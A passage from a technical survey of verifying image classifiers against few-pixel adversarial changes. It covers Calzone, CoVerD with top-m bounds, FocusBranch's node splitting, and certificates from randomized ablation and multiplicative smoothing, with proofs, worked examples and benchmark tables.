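Shapira and colleagues tested Calzone on several datasets and networks with m up to 5. It usually finished within a few minutes, and the hardest cases, such as those with m = 5, took a few hours. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming alone failed to scale even at m = 3. Calzone uses the same kind of solver, but only for the small sets that faster checks cannot settle.

CoVerD's experiments included one fully connected network and four convolutional ones for MNIST, two convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and one for CIFAR-10. Most were small, with 1,000 to about 4,900 neurons, but the largest MNIST network had 34,688. The time limit was five hours per image. CoVerD reduced the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with Calzone and could handle larger values of m.

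The gain is substantial for a fixed m, but the problem grows quickly with m. With blocks of 50 pixels on a 28 by 28 image, going from m = 5 to m = 6 multiplies the minimum number of blocks by about 18. Larger networks and colour images are also harder to verify. According to Deng and colleagues, earlier studies tested the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network only at m = 3. The linear bounds on these two networks are so loose that the mixed-integer solver has to do much of the verification.

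Later verifiers outperform both systems. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster by adding top-m bounds to its box verifier, which no longer has to prove that a block of 50 pixels can withstand 50 changes when only five are allowed. Deng and colleagues compared the original CoVerD with their FocusBranch at m = 5, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. CoVerD verified 100 of 740 images and FocusBranch verified 641. The original CoVerD experiments allowed ten times as long, so CoVerD might have verified more images with that limit.

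## Exact linear bounds from the convex hull of few-pixel changes

Calzone and CoVerD check a block of pixels by letting all of them change at once, although the property allows only m changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (AAAI 2026) account for this limit. They describe the convex hull of the few-pixel domain, show that the top-m rule gives exact bounds over it, and build the rule into CoVerD. A feature is again a pixel with all its colour channels, but the theorem is easiest to state for greyscale images, where each pixel has one value.

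### The shape of the hull

Let pixel i have the original value xᵢ and the legal range [aᵢ, bᵢ]. Its scaled distance δᵢ(x′) is the share of the available room that a change uses up:

δᵢ(x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/(bᵢ − xᵢ) if the pixel has gone up,

δᵢ(x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(xᵢ − aᵢ) if it has gone down,

and 0 if it has not changed. The distance reaches 1 at either end of the range, even when one end is much further from xᵢ than the other. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the new value is 0.3. Starting from 0, the scaled distance is 0.3. Starting from 0.7, the pixel has moved down by 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, so the distance is about 0.24.

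The theorem states that the convex hull of the few-pixel domain consists of exactly those images in the box of legal values that satisfy

δ₁(x′) + … + δₙ(x′) ≤ m.

Without the box, this inequality describes a polytope (a flat-sided solid). It is a lopsided version of the l1 ball, the set of points whose absolute changes add up to at most a fixed total. Neither the box nor the polytope contains the other. In the earlier example with three features at zero, ranges from −1 to 1 and m = 2, the midpoint (½, ½, ½) has a total of 1.5 and belongs to the hull. The corner (1, 1, 1) has a total of 3, so only the box contains it. The point (2, 0, 0) has a total of 2, but its first value is out of range, so only the polytope contains it.

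The theorem holds for any ranges, so it also covers the count-limited domain. If each range is [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε], the hull contains the inputs in which no feature changes by more than ε and the total change is at most mε.

### Why the theorem holds

One half of the proof shows that the intersection of the box and the polytope contains the hull. A changed pixel has a scaled distance of at most 1, so the scaled distances in an image with at most m changed pixels sum to at most m. Every such image therefore lies in both the box and the polytope. Both are convex, so they also contain the hull.

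For the other half, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use extreme points, which are the points of a set that do not lie halfway between two other points of the set. The corners of a cube are extreme, but the other points on its edges are not. By the Krein–Milman theorem, a closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, so they only need to show that every extreme point of the intersection changes at most m pixels.

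A point of the intersection is not extreme if some pixel has a scaled distance strictly between 0 and 1. If the scaled distances total less than m, that pixel can move slightly in both directions without leaving the intersection, so the point lies halfway between two other points of the intersection. If they total exactly m, the pixel cannot move outwards on its own, but a second pixel must also have a fractional distance because m is a whole number. One distance can then rise while the other falls by the same amount, or the reverse, so the point again lies halfway between two others.

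Every scaled distance is therefore 0 or 1 at an extreme point. The distances add up to at most m, so at most m pixels have changed.

### Exact bounds for linear functions

The top-m rule gives the exact maximum of a linear function over the few-pixel domain when each pixel's contribution is measured within its own range. The maximum over the convex hull is the same, because every point of the hull is a weighted average of permitted images. The function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those images, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

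A verifier can therefore compute the bounds without using the theorem. The theorem shows what a successful proof covers, including images in which many pixels have changed a little.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen apply the rule to every neuron in every layer, whereas Chiang and colleagues used it only in the first.

Using the correct ranges matters in practice. The auto_LiRPA library's own code for count limits assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, but many networks take standardised inputs, where an MNIST pixel typically ranges from about −0.4 to 2.8. Deng and colleagues found that the library reported some images as verified although other tools had found adversarial examples for them. They trace the problem to this implementation and note that the underlying method is sound.

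### Colour channels

A colour pixel's contribution is the sum of its three channels' contributions, each computed with the channel at the worse end of its range. The verifier ranks pixels by these sums.

Suppose the three channels of one pixel can add 0.5, 0 and 0 to a linear function, and those of another can add 0.2 each. If only one pixel may change (m = 1), the largest possible increase is 0.6, from the second pixel. A verifier that ranked single channel values would allow an increase of only 0.5 and might certify a false property. Allowing any three channel values to change would be sound but loose, because the bound would rise to 0.9 by combining 0.5 from the first pixel with 0.4 from the second.

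The hull changes in a similar way. Each pixel contributes only the largest of its three channels' scaled distances to the sum that may not exceed m. Once one channel has reached the end of its range, the other two can move anywhere within theirs without increasing the sum.

### A worked example

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the bounds on a small network with three inputs between −1 and 1. The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and m = 2. The network computes

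z₁ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃,

z₂ = −4x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃,

output = 8 + 2 ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂),

and the verifier has to prove that the output is never negative.

At the original input, z₁ is 3.95. The three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Over the box, all three reductions apply and the lower bound is −12. The top-m rule subtracts only the two largest and gives −10.6. Over the polytope alone, the third input can use up the whole limit by moving twice as far as its range allows, so the verifier subtracts 11.55 twice and the bound is −19.15.

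| | Box | Top-m rule | Polytope alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on z₁ | −12 | −10.6 | −19.15 |
| Upper bound on z₂ | 9 | 7.95 | 8.75 |
| Lower bound on the output | −1 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

In all three cases, the interval for z₁ extends at least as far below zero as above it, so the verifier uses 0 as the linear lower bound for ReLU(z₁). The output is then at least 8 minus the upper bound on z₂, and only the top-m rule makes that upper bound small enough to prove the property.

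Its bound of 0.05 is also the true minimum, which the network reaches at (−1, 1, 0.65). The property is false on the two larger sets, so even a perfect verifier could not prove it there. The box contains (−1, 1, 0.7), where the output is −0.1, and the polytope contains (−1.14, 0.8, 0.65), where the output is −0.11.

### Nearly equal volumes, very different bounds

The polytope alone looks like a good substitute for the hull when compared by volume. The polytope's volume is mⁿ/n! times that of the box. The hull's volume, as a fraction of the box's, equals the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at most m. Neither formula depends on the original image.

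With three pixels and m = 2, the polytope is 60% larger than the hull. With 20 pixels the excess is about 0.002%, and for an MNIST image with m = 5 it is less than one part in 10⁷³. For such an image, the box is more than 10¹³⁸² times as large as the hull.

Yet the polytope often gives worse bounds than the box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took three MNIST networks with one image each and drew 500 random blocks of pixels for each block size, up to 200 pixels. They then counted how many blocks each method could certify for m from 1 to 6. For m above 4, the box bounds certified more blocks than the polytope bounds. The top-m rule never did worse than the box, and its advantage was often largest for small m or large blocks. It also did much better than the polytope for every m above 1. (At m = 1 the two formulas are the same.)

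The reason is that a linear function takes its largest value at a corner, and each corner of the polytope is the tip of a long spike, where one pixel has moved m times as far as allowed. With m = 5, the part of a spike outside the box is a copy of half the polytope at four fifths of the size. Shrinking a shape to four fifths in each of 784 dimensions leaves about 10⁻⁷⁶ of its volume, so the spikes determine the bound even though they add almost nothing to the volume.

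The gap between the polytope bound and the exact value depends on the weights. The polytope bound is m times the largest contribution, while the exact value is the sum of the m largest. The two agree if those m contributions are equal, but if a single pixel dominates, the polytope bound is almost m times the exact value. The simplex that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used for word substitutions has the same weakness. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, that team had considered working with the hull itself infeasible.

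### Exact at the input, inexact at the neurons

The top-m rule is exact for linear functions, but the verifier still has to replace each kinked ReLU neuron with straight lines. Consider the margin

1.25 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂),

where both inputs are originally 0, range from −1 to 1, and only one of them may change. The two ReLU terms never add up to more than 1, so the margin is always at least 0.25. The interval [−1, 1] for each neuron is exact. But the upper lines are (x₁ + 1)/2 and (x₂ + 1)/2, and their sum can reach 1.5 when one input changes. The bound on the margin is −0.25, and the proof fails.

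The error comes from the neuron whose input has not changed. It outputs 0, but its upper line gives ½. With 100 such neurons, each attached to its own input, the upper lines would add up to as much as 50.5, although the true maximum would still be 1. The count limit does not reduce the constant ½ in each line, because it is present even when no input changes.

Deng and colleagues point out that a verifier could combine the top-m rule with other lines, for instance by adjusting the lower lines as α-CROWN does. That would not help in this example, because the error comes from the upper lines, which are already the best possible for a single neuron. Splitting the domain does help. If only x₁ may vary, the second neuron is fixed at 0 and the bound becomes 0.25, which is exact.

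Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how serious the problem is by running the top-m bounds alone on whole images, with m = 1. They used the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and took the true number of robust images from Calzone. The table also includes their later results with CoVerD for larger m.

| Network | Robust images, m = 1 | Proved by top-m bounds alone, m = 1 | m in the CoVerD test | Speed-up of CoVerD on robust images |
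|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 97 | 94 | 4 | 4.68 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 95 | 36 | 5 | 7.07 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 93 | 57 | 6 | 5.89 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 94 | 43 | 5 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 94 | 0 | 3 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 75 | 0 | 5 | 3.17 |
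| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 83 | 0 | 4 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 61 | 0 | 3 | 1.45 |

The bounds proved 94 of 97 robust cases on the fully connected network but only 36 of 95 on the small convolutional network without adversarial training. They proved none of the 219 robust cases on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a poor result for such a small domain, because with m = 1 a verifier could check each pixel separately, in 784 checks for a greyscale image and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image.

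Convolution probably explains part of the difference between the networks, as it probably did in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. Deng and colleagues note that the linear bounds in convolutional networks often depend on only a few pixels, so limiting how many pixels may change discards little.

### Top-m bounds inside CoVerD

CoVerD already splits the image into blocks of at most 200 pixels, which leaves fewer neurons with an uncertain sign. The original version checks the full box for each block, while Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version checks only the images in which at most m pixels of the block have changed. More of these checks succeed on large blocks, so CoVerD can start with larger blocks and needs fewer of them.

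The new check takes about as long as the old one. In the original program, each GPU thread adds up the contributions of some of the pixels, and the threads then combine their sums. In the new program, each thread also keeps a list of its m most extreme contributions, and the threads merge these lists.

The team compared the two versions on the first ten test images for each network, at the largest m used in CoVerD's earlier experiments. They ran each test with three random seeds and a limit of five hours per image. The speed-ups on robust images, listed in the table above, have a geometric mean of 3.16.

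These figures understate the gain because they leave out images on which the original CoVerD timed out with all three seeds. The new version solved six such images in 59 to 201 minutes each. Both versions failed on one Fashion-MNIST image.

The Fashion-MNIST networks became about three times faster to verify, although the same bounds had proved nothing on whole images at m = 1. The gains were smallest on the large MNIST network and on CIFAR-10, where the exact solver handles much of the verification, so tighter linear bounds can save less time.

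Images that are not robust usually showed little or no speed-up, because even tighter bounds cannot certify a block that allows an adversarial example. Seven networks had such images, and for six of them the speed-up on these images was between 0.85 and 1.38. It was 4.99 for the seventh, mostly because of one image on which the original CoVerD took between 15 and 135 minutes depending on the seed.

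Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tried the polytope bounds inside CoVerD on the fully connected MNIST network. As the tests on random blocks had suggested, this version was slower than the original, which uses plain boxes.

Deng and colleagues also included the new version in their comparison at m = 5. It verified 375 of the 740 cases, while the original CoVerD verified 100. The number rose from 1 to 179 of 421 cases on fully connected networks, and from 99 to 196 of 319 on convolutional networks. Architecture may not fully explain the larger gain on fully connected networks, because five of those six networks had been trained against few-pixel changes, which generally makes robustness easier to prove.

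## FocusBranch: splitting the few-pixel domain step by step

Even with top-m bounds, CoVerD divides the few-pixel domain only by picking a block of pixels and forbidding all changes outside it. Every set of m pixels must fit inside some block, so CoVerD needs a great many blocks when m is 5 or 6. Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, can also reserve some of the m changes for a chosen set of pixels and let the others fall anywhere in the image. A feature is again a pixel with all its colour channels.

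### Nodes between the whole image and a block

FocusBranch calls each part of the domain a node. Each node has a set S of pixels and a level l from 0 to m, where S has at least l pixels. (Here l is a count, not the lower end of an interval.) The node contains every image in the few-pixel domain with at most m − l changed pixels outside S. These images may still have more than l changed pixels inside S.

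Deng and colleagues give an example with eight pixels, m = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An image that changes pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the node because only two of them, 5 and 6, lie outside S. An image that changes pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not belong, because three of them lie outside S. The node includes 53 of the 70 possible sets of four pixels.

At level 0 with an empty S, the node is the whole few-pixel domain. At level m no pixel outside S may change, so the node is a block of the kind that CoVerD checks with top-m bounds. The levels in between give FocusBranch domains that the earlier verifiers lacked. (FAME, the explanation method covered later, also treats one set of features differently from the rest.)

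### Two ways to split a node

If the linear bounds cannot prove a node robust, FocusBranch replaces it with smaller nodes that together contain the same images.

When S has more than l pixels, the program keeps the level unchanged and uses a covering design to cover S with smaller sets. Together, these sets must cover every l-pixel subset of S, rather than every m-pixel subset as in Calzone. In the example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of pixels from S. An image in the node that changes four pixels changes at least two in S. Some triple contains two of these, so at most two changes lie outside that triple. If an image changes fewer than two pixels of S, some triple contains any pixel it changes there.

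When S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds a pixel to S and raises the level by one. The node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 has six children at level 3, whose sets are {1, 3, v} for v = 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. An image that changes a pixel outside {1, 3} belongs to the child that adds that pixel. An image that changes no pixel outside {1, 3} belongs to all six children.

This splitting ends when S has m pixels and the level is m. If the bounds still fail there, FocusBranch passes the m free pixels to a mixed-integer solver, as Calzone does. Every split either shrinks S or raises the level, so the process always ends. It is sound and complete if the solver is.

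Proofs at low levels can greatly reduce the number of checks. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels but only 306,936 pairs. With m = 5, a proof for one pair at level 2 covers about 79 million sets of five, because the other three changes may fall anywhere. If the bounds proved every pair, the verifier would need about a quarter as many checks as the smallest conceivable covering with 50-pixel blocks.

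FocusBranch also avoids many checks when only some pairs fail. The node for {1, 3, 5} at level 3 lies inside the level-2 nodes for {1, 3}, {1, 5} and {3, 5}, so a proof for any of these pairs also covers the triple. The program therefore checks a triple only if all three of its pairs have failed, and it applies the same test at higher levels.

*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar split for a different task. Its networks identify which entries in a list of numbers are non-zero, using fewer measurements than there are entries. The verifier proves that they do so for every list with, say, five non-zero entries out of 50. In 5,000 sampled parts of the domain, the bounds were tighter when fewer combinations of non-zero entries remained possible. The verifier therefore makes one child for each entry that could be the next non-zero one,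 and sets all the entries it skips to zero. If it split on whether one particular entry is zero, the branch where that entry is zero would keep nine tenths of the combinations in this example.

Setting the skipped entries to zero prevents the children from overlapping and tightens their bounds slightly. Deng and colleagues decided against it because it would give each node only one parent whose proof could cover it. The node for {1, 3, 5} would then need its own check if the proof for {1, 3} failed, even if the proof for {3, 5} succeeded.

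### The largest value of a linear function over a node

The verifier needs a version of the top-m rule that respects S and l. For a linear function g, let cᵥ be the most that pixel v can add to g within its legal range, with all its channels counted together. Then

max g over the node = g(x) + the sum of the l largest cᵥ inside S + the sum of the m − l largest cᵥ among all remaining pixels.

The remaining pixels include those in S that the first sum did not use. The minimum is computed the same way, using the most that each pixel can subtract.

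The proof starts from the fact that no cᵥ is negative, since a pixel can always keep its original value. Some best choice therefore uses all m changes. When exactly m pixels change, having at most m − l of them outside S is the same as having at least l inside it.

Now suppose a best choice leaves out pixel p, one of the l largest contributors in S. The choice still contains at least l pixels of S, so one of them, q, is not among those l largest. Replacing q with p keeps the number of changes inside S the same and cannot lower the total. Repeating this swap brings in all l largest contributors in S. They satisfy the node's condition by themselves, so the other m − l changes can go to the largest remaining contributors, inside or outside S.

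Suppose that pixels 1 to 8 in the example can add 3, 9, 1, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 to g. Over the whole domain, g can rise by at most 28, when pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 change. All four lie outside S, but the node allows only two changes there. The formula therefore adds the values for pixels 7 and 1, which are in S, to those for pixels 2 and 4, which gives 24.

The argument does not depend on how wide the ranges are, so it also holds for the count-limited domain, where each feature may move by at most ε. However, Deng and colleagues tested only few-pixel changes.

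### Why the children have tighter bounds

A child contains only images that its parent also contains, so a split cannot increase the maximum of a given linear function. With the numbers above, the triples {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} allow rises of 24, 22 and 23, compared with 24 for their parent. For the node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2, the rise is 21, and its six children give the following values.

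| Pixel added to {1, 3} | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in g | 21 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

Adding pixel 2 or 4 does not help, because the parent's bound already used both. Adding pixel 8 helps most, because it uses one of the four changes on a pixel that contributes little. If a few pixels dominate the bounds in a network, most sets S contain none of them and are comparatively easy to prove. The program then has to split only the nodes whose sets contain several of these dominant pixels.

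FocusBranch applies the formula at every neuron, and the ranking of the pixels differs between neurons, so a split that leaves one neuron's interval unchanged may narrow many others. Narrower intervals reduce the error of the lines that replace the ReLU neurons. Deng and colleagues say that the final bound on the margin improves "in practice", but do not prove that it always does. A narrower interval can make the verifier choose a different lower line for a neuron, and that line may give a looser bound on the margin.

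### Choosing the starting level

Low levels have few nodes but loose bounds, and the bounds tighten at higher levels as the number of nodes grows far too large to check one by one. FocusBranch chooses a starting level for each image by sampling nodes with sets of various sizes at every level and recording how often the bounds prove them and how long this takes.

For each level, a version of Calzone's dynamic programming estimates the time needed to cover the image and split the sets that fail. The planner then adds the expected time at higher levels. If the bounds prove a share p of the l-pixel sets at level l, the planner estimates that a share (1 − p)² of all (l + 1)-pixel sets will need checking. Deng and colleagues concede that this formula is inaccurate but report that it works.

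At low levels, the program usually starts from every set of l pixels. From level 3 upwards, it can instead start from one of CoVerD's coverings, whose blocks vary in size. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* reports that, for m = 5, these coverings have 15% fewer blocks than the Schönheim lower bound for blocks of equal size, while Calzone's coverings had 8.4 times as many blocks as that bound.

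Random sampling can miss a small number of very hard nodes, which would make large starting sets look better than they are. The planner therefore also runs a search that starts from the whole domain and repeatedly splits the nodes with the worst bounds. If this search reaches a level with nodes that the bounds cannot prove, the planner limits the average starting-set size at that level to 15 pixels.

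### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected networks for MNIST and seven convolutional networks (four for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10). Eight of the 13 came from CoVerD's experiments, and the other five were fully connected networks trained to resist few-pixel changes. Most tests used 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image, on a server with four H100 GPUs.

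Before verification, the team searched for adversarial examples with the σ-zero attack algorithm. They removed every case for which σ-zero, an earlier verifier or FocusBranch at a smaller m had found a successful attack. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 cases.

| m | Cases without a known attack | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with top-m bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
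| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

The original CoVerD, with box bounds, proved 100 cases at m = 5. At m = 3 the two newer verifiers prove almost the same cases, but FocusBranch is often much faster. On the smallest network it took less than 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for CoVerD with top-m bounds.

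The percentages would be lower if they included images with known attacks. Eleven of the networks were tested at every m, and together they classified 1,058 images correctly. At m = 5, known attacks ruled out 318 of these, FocusBranch proved 641 robust, and 99 remained undecided. At m = 6, the figures were 412, 367 and 279. All undecided cases count as timeouts, including any the program skipped because it expected them to take more than twice the time limit.

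Removing known attacks also hides a weakness of FocusBranch. It works through the nodes level by level, so it may take a long time to reach the small sets on which the exact solver could find an adversarial example. The paper recommends running an attack algorithm first, as was done in its experiments.

The tests on the two most difficult networks covered only m = 3 and ten images each. On the large MNIST network, with an hour per image, FocusBranch proved eight of nine cases and CoVerD with top-m bounds proved seven. FocusBranch was between 2.2 and 2.7 times as fast on those seven.

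On CIFAR-10, FocusBranch proved four of five cases. The team's server could not run the rival program with the 50 solver processes previously used for this network, so the team took the rival's times from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, who ran it on eight A100 GPUs with a five-hour limit. Three of those runs finished within 30 minutes. The comparison is weak because the hardware differed.

FocusBranch called its exact solver, Gurobi, in only 206 of the 2,799 proved cases (7.4%). Linear bounds alone were enough for the rest. When Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN on the smallest network, FocusBranch became ten times slower on average.

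Gurobi was also run on whole few-pixel domains, without splitting them into nodes. It proved 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks and none on the convolutional ones. On the fully connected networks, FocusBranch proved 1,599 cases and CoVerD with top-m bounds proved 1,235, so a general-purpose solver did about as well on these small networks as the best earlier specialised verifier.

### How much comes from the new splits

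FocusBranch sends many nodes to the GPU in one batch, which CoVerD with top-m bounds cannot do. Part of its lead therefore comes from better use of the hardware. An ablation study, in which the team switched off parts of the program, helps to separate the two effects. It used a fully connected network at m = 5, with 70 cases:

- the full program proved 61;
- starting always at level m, which leaves only covering designs, it proved 56;
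- starting always at level 0, which leaves only the addition of single pixels, it proved 49.

When it starts at level m, FocusBranch is essentially the same algorithm as CoVerD with top-m bounds, which proved only 31 of these 70 cases. Most of FocusBranch's lead on this network therefore has little to do with the lower levels, and batching probably explains much of it.

In a second test, Deng and colleagues ran both programs on a single GPU without batching or parallel work, at m = 5 and 6 for most networks and at m = 3 for the two hardest. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still proved 292 cases, compared with 197 for the other program, and was 5.5 times as fast where both succeeded. On four of these networks, FocusBranch proved 268 cases under these restrictions, while the other program proved 201 with full parallelism. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved fewer cases than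 the other program (140 against 155) and was only 1.1 times as fast.

FocusBranch also started below level m far more often for fully connected networks (1,372 of 1,599 proofs) than for convolutional ones (16 of 1,200). This is again because linear bounds in convolutional networks often depend on only a few pixels. Below level m, at least one change can fall anywhere, so each neuron's bound must allow for a change to the pixel that most influences that neuron. At level m, all changes must stay inside S, and many neurons do not depend on any pixel in S.

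Researchers have also tried to save time by reusing parts of earlier proofs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, using boxes generated by Calzone and CoVerD. Their tool was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

Small differences between the verifiers mean little, because the number of proofs varies from run to run. When Deng and colleagues repeated the single-GPU test on the network from the ablation study at m = 5, FocusBranch went from 15 proofs to 18, and CoVerD with top-m bounds went from 18 to 12. They attribute this to small variations in the measured times, which can change the splitting plan. A later version of FocusBranch smooths these measurements and produced the same plan in every repeated test, but the published results come from the version without smoothing.

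## Certificates from random masking, for predictions and for explanations

The verifiers covered so far prove a property of a given network, and loose linear bounds limit them to fairly small networks. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid linear bounds by changing the classifier. Their method, randomized ablation, hides most of an image's pixels at random, classifies the rest with a network, and repeats this thousands of times. Each pixel, with all its colour channels, counts as one feature. The most frequent classification becomes the prediction. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the classifications in which at least one changed pixel is visible.

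### How many votes an attacker can change

Each copy of the image keeps k of its n pixels, and every set of k pixels is equally likely. Let x′ be an image that differs from x in m pixels. If a kept set contains none of these m pixels, the masked copies of x and x′ are identical, so the network gives the same vote for both. Of the C(n, k) possible sets, C(n − m, k) avoid all the changed pixels. The chance that a set touches at least one of them is therefore

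Δ = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

Even if the attacker could redirect all of these votes, the share for any class would change by at most Δ. If the predicted class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes at x, it therefore keeps a majority at every x′. A lead of more than 2Δ over every rival would also be enough, but the verifier would then have to estimate the shares of all classes at once. Levine and Feizi use the simpler condition.

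In their main MNIST setting, n = 784 and k = 45. One changed pixel is visible in 45/784 of the copies, or 5.7%. For m = 8,

Δ = 1 − (739/784)(738/783) … (732/777) ≈ 0.378,

so the predicted class needs more than 87.8% of the votes. For m = 11 it needs 98.0%. For m = 12, Δ exceeds ½ and even a unanimous vote certifies nothing.

No computer can go through all sets of 45 pixels, so Levine and Feizi estimate the shares from random samples. They use 1,000 masks to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its share that holds with 95% confidence. To certify an image for m = 8, roughly 8,840 of the 10,000 votes must be for the leading class.

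Choosing k involves a trade-off. The table gives their MNIST results for several values of k, and its last column follows from the formula for Δ.

| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy without attack | Median certified m | Largest m a unanimous vote could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With ten visible pixels, the network makes too many mistakes to produce large majorities. With 100, the votes are nearly unanimous for most images, but an attacker can affect so many of those votes that the certificates stay small.

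The method also works on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. With k = 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels visible, the median certificate was 16 pixels over all 400 test images and 33 over those certified for the correct class. For this k, the formula allows at most 34, so k rather than the network's mistakes limited many of these certificates. The vote classified 61.0% of the images correctly, while an ordinary network of the same type reaches about 76%.

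Hidden pixels need a separate code because black is a valid pixel value. Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, so the input did not show which pixels were genuine. This method's median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels.

### A certificate for the vote

The certificate applies to the voting classifier. It does not show that the underlying network, given the complete image, would withstand even a small change. Checking a network already in use therefore still requires a verifier such as FocusBranch.

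The guarantee is also statistical. At 95% confidence, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, but more samples can reduce this risk with little effect on the results. When Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet certification with 100,000 masks and 99.9% confidence, the medians did not change. The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible masks, so a prediction from a finite sample can still differ from that vote. The program abstains when the leading classes are too close.

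Deng and colleagues object that each prediction requires running the network thousands of times instead of once. But the number of runs does not grow with m or with the size of the network, and the proof does not depend on the network's structure. Randomized ablation could therefore certify a 50-layer network on ImageNet in 2019, while the exact few-pixel verifiers still have difficulty with a network of 34,688 neurons on MNIST.

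The certificates can be far from tight. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier on 275 images, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, while the certified median was 8. The true median lies between the two. Chiang and colleagues' interval bounds did better than randomized ablation on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. Randomized ablation certified fewer than half of the MNIST images at m = 9 for every k that Levine and Feizi tried, but with a suitable k it certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 images at m = 7.

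If the changed pixels must all lie in one small patch, random sampling is unnecessary. Levine and Feizi (2020) use this restriction in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* to give certificates without statistical uncertainty.

### Revealing features instead of changing them

Random masking can also certify explanations. Feature attribution methods, such as the popular LIME and SHAP, score each feature by its importance to a prediction, and users often keep only the top-scoring features as the explanation. The explanation acts as a mask that leaves the selected features visible and sets the others to zero. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example in which a network recognises a goldfish from only the patches of a photograph selected by the explanation, but predicts an axolotl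 when one more patch is made visible.

They call an explanation stable if revealing any further features leaves the prediction unchanged. With h hidden features, there are 2ʰ sets to check, so they also define two limited versions:

- An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if the prediction stays the same whenever at most r hidden features are revealed.
- It is decrementally stable with radius r if the prediction from the explanation also holds for the complete input with at most r features hidden, none of them from the explanation.

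Like m, the radius r limits how many features may change. But incremental stability starts from the masked input, and the only permitted change is to restore a feature to its original value. An attacker cannot shift a feature by up to ε or choose a new value for it. An abductive explanation gives a different guarantee, which allows the features outside it to take any value in the domain.

### Certifying every small addition

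Xue and colleagues obtain their guarantee by multiplicative smoothing, or MuS. The smoothed classifier averages the network's class probabilities over random masks, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. It applies these masks on top of the explanation. Revealing r more features changes what the network receives only if the random mask keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability at most λr. No class probability can therefore move by more than λr. The gap between the two leading classes shrinks by at most 2λr, and the prediction holds as long as

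r ≤ (gap between the two leading probabilities)/(2λ).

The reasoning is the same as for randomized ablation, with λ in place of k/n. MuS uses the bound λr where ablation computes the exact chance. The bound is less precise, but it holds even if the masking choices for different features depend on each other. Xue and colleagues therefore generate each mask from one shared random number, so that only 64 different masks exist. The program evaluates all 64 and gets the exact average, so the certificate needs no confidence level.

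The certified radii are small. The gap cannot exceed 1, so no certificate is possible for λ above ½. At λ = ¼, a gap of 0.5 certifies one additional feature, and certifying two would require a gap of 1, which means complete certainty. Smaller values of λ allow larger radii but hide more of the input, which lowers accuracy.

For such radii, a program could try every addition. The image experiments divide each photograph into 64 patches and select 16 as the explanation. There are 1,177 ways to reveal at most two of the other 48, and checking them all would prove the property for the original, unsmoothed network. Xue and colleagues do check every single-patch addition in a side experiment. At λ = ⅛, where the limit is four patches, the number of checks rises to 213,053 and smoothing has a clearer advantage.

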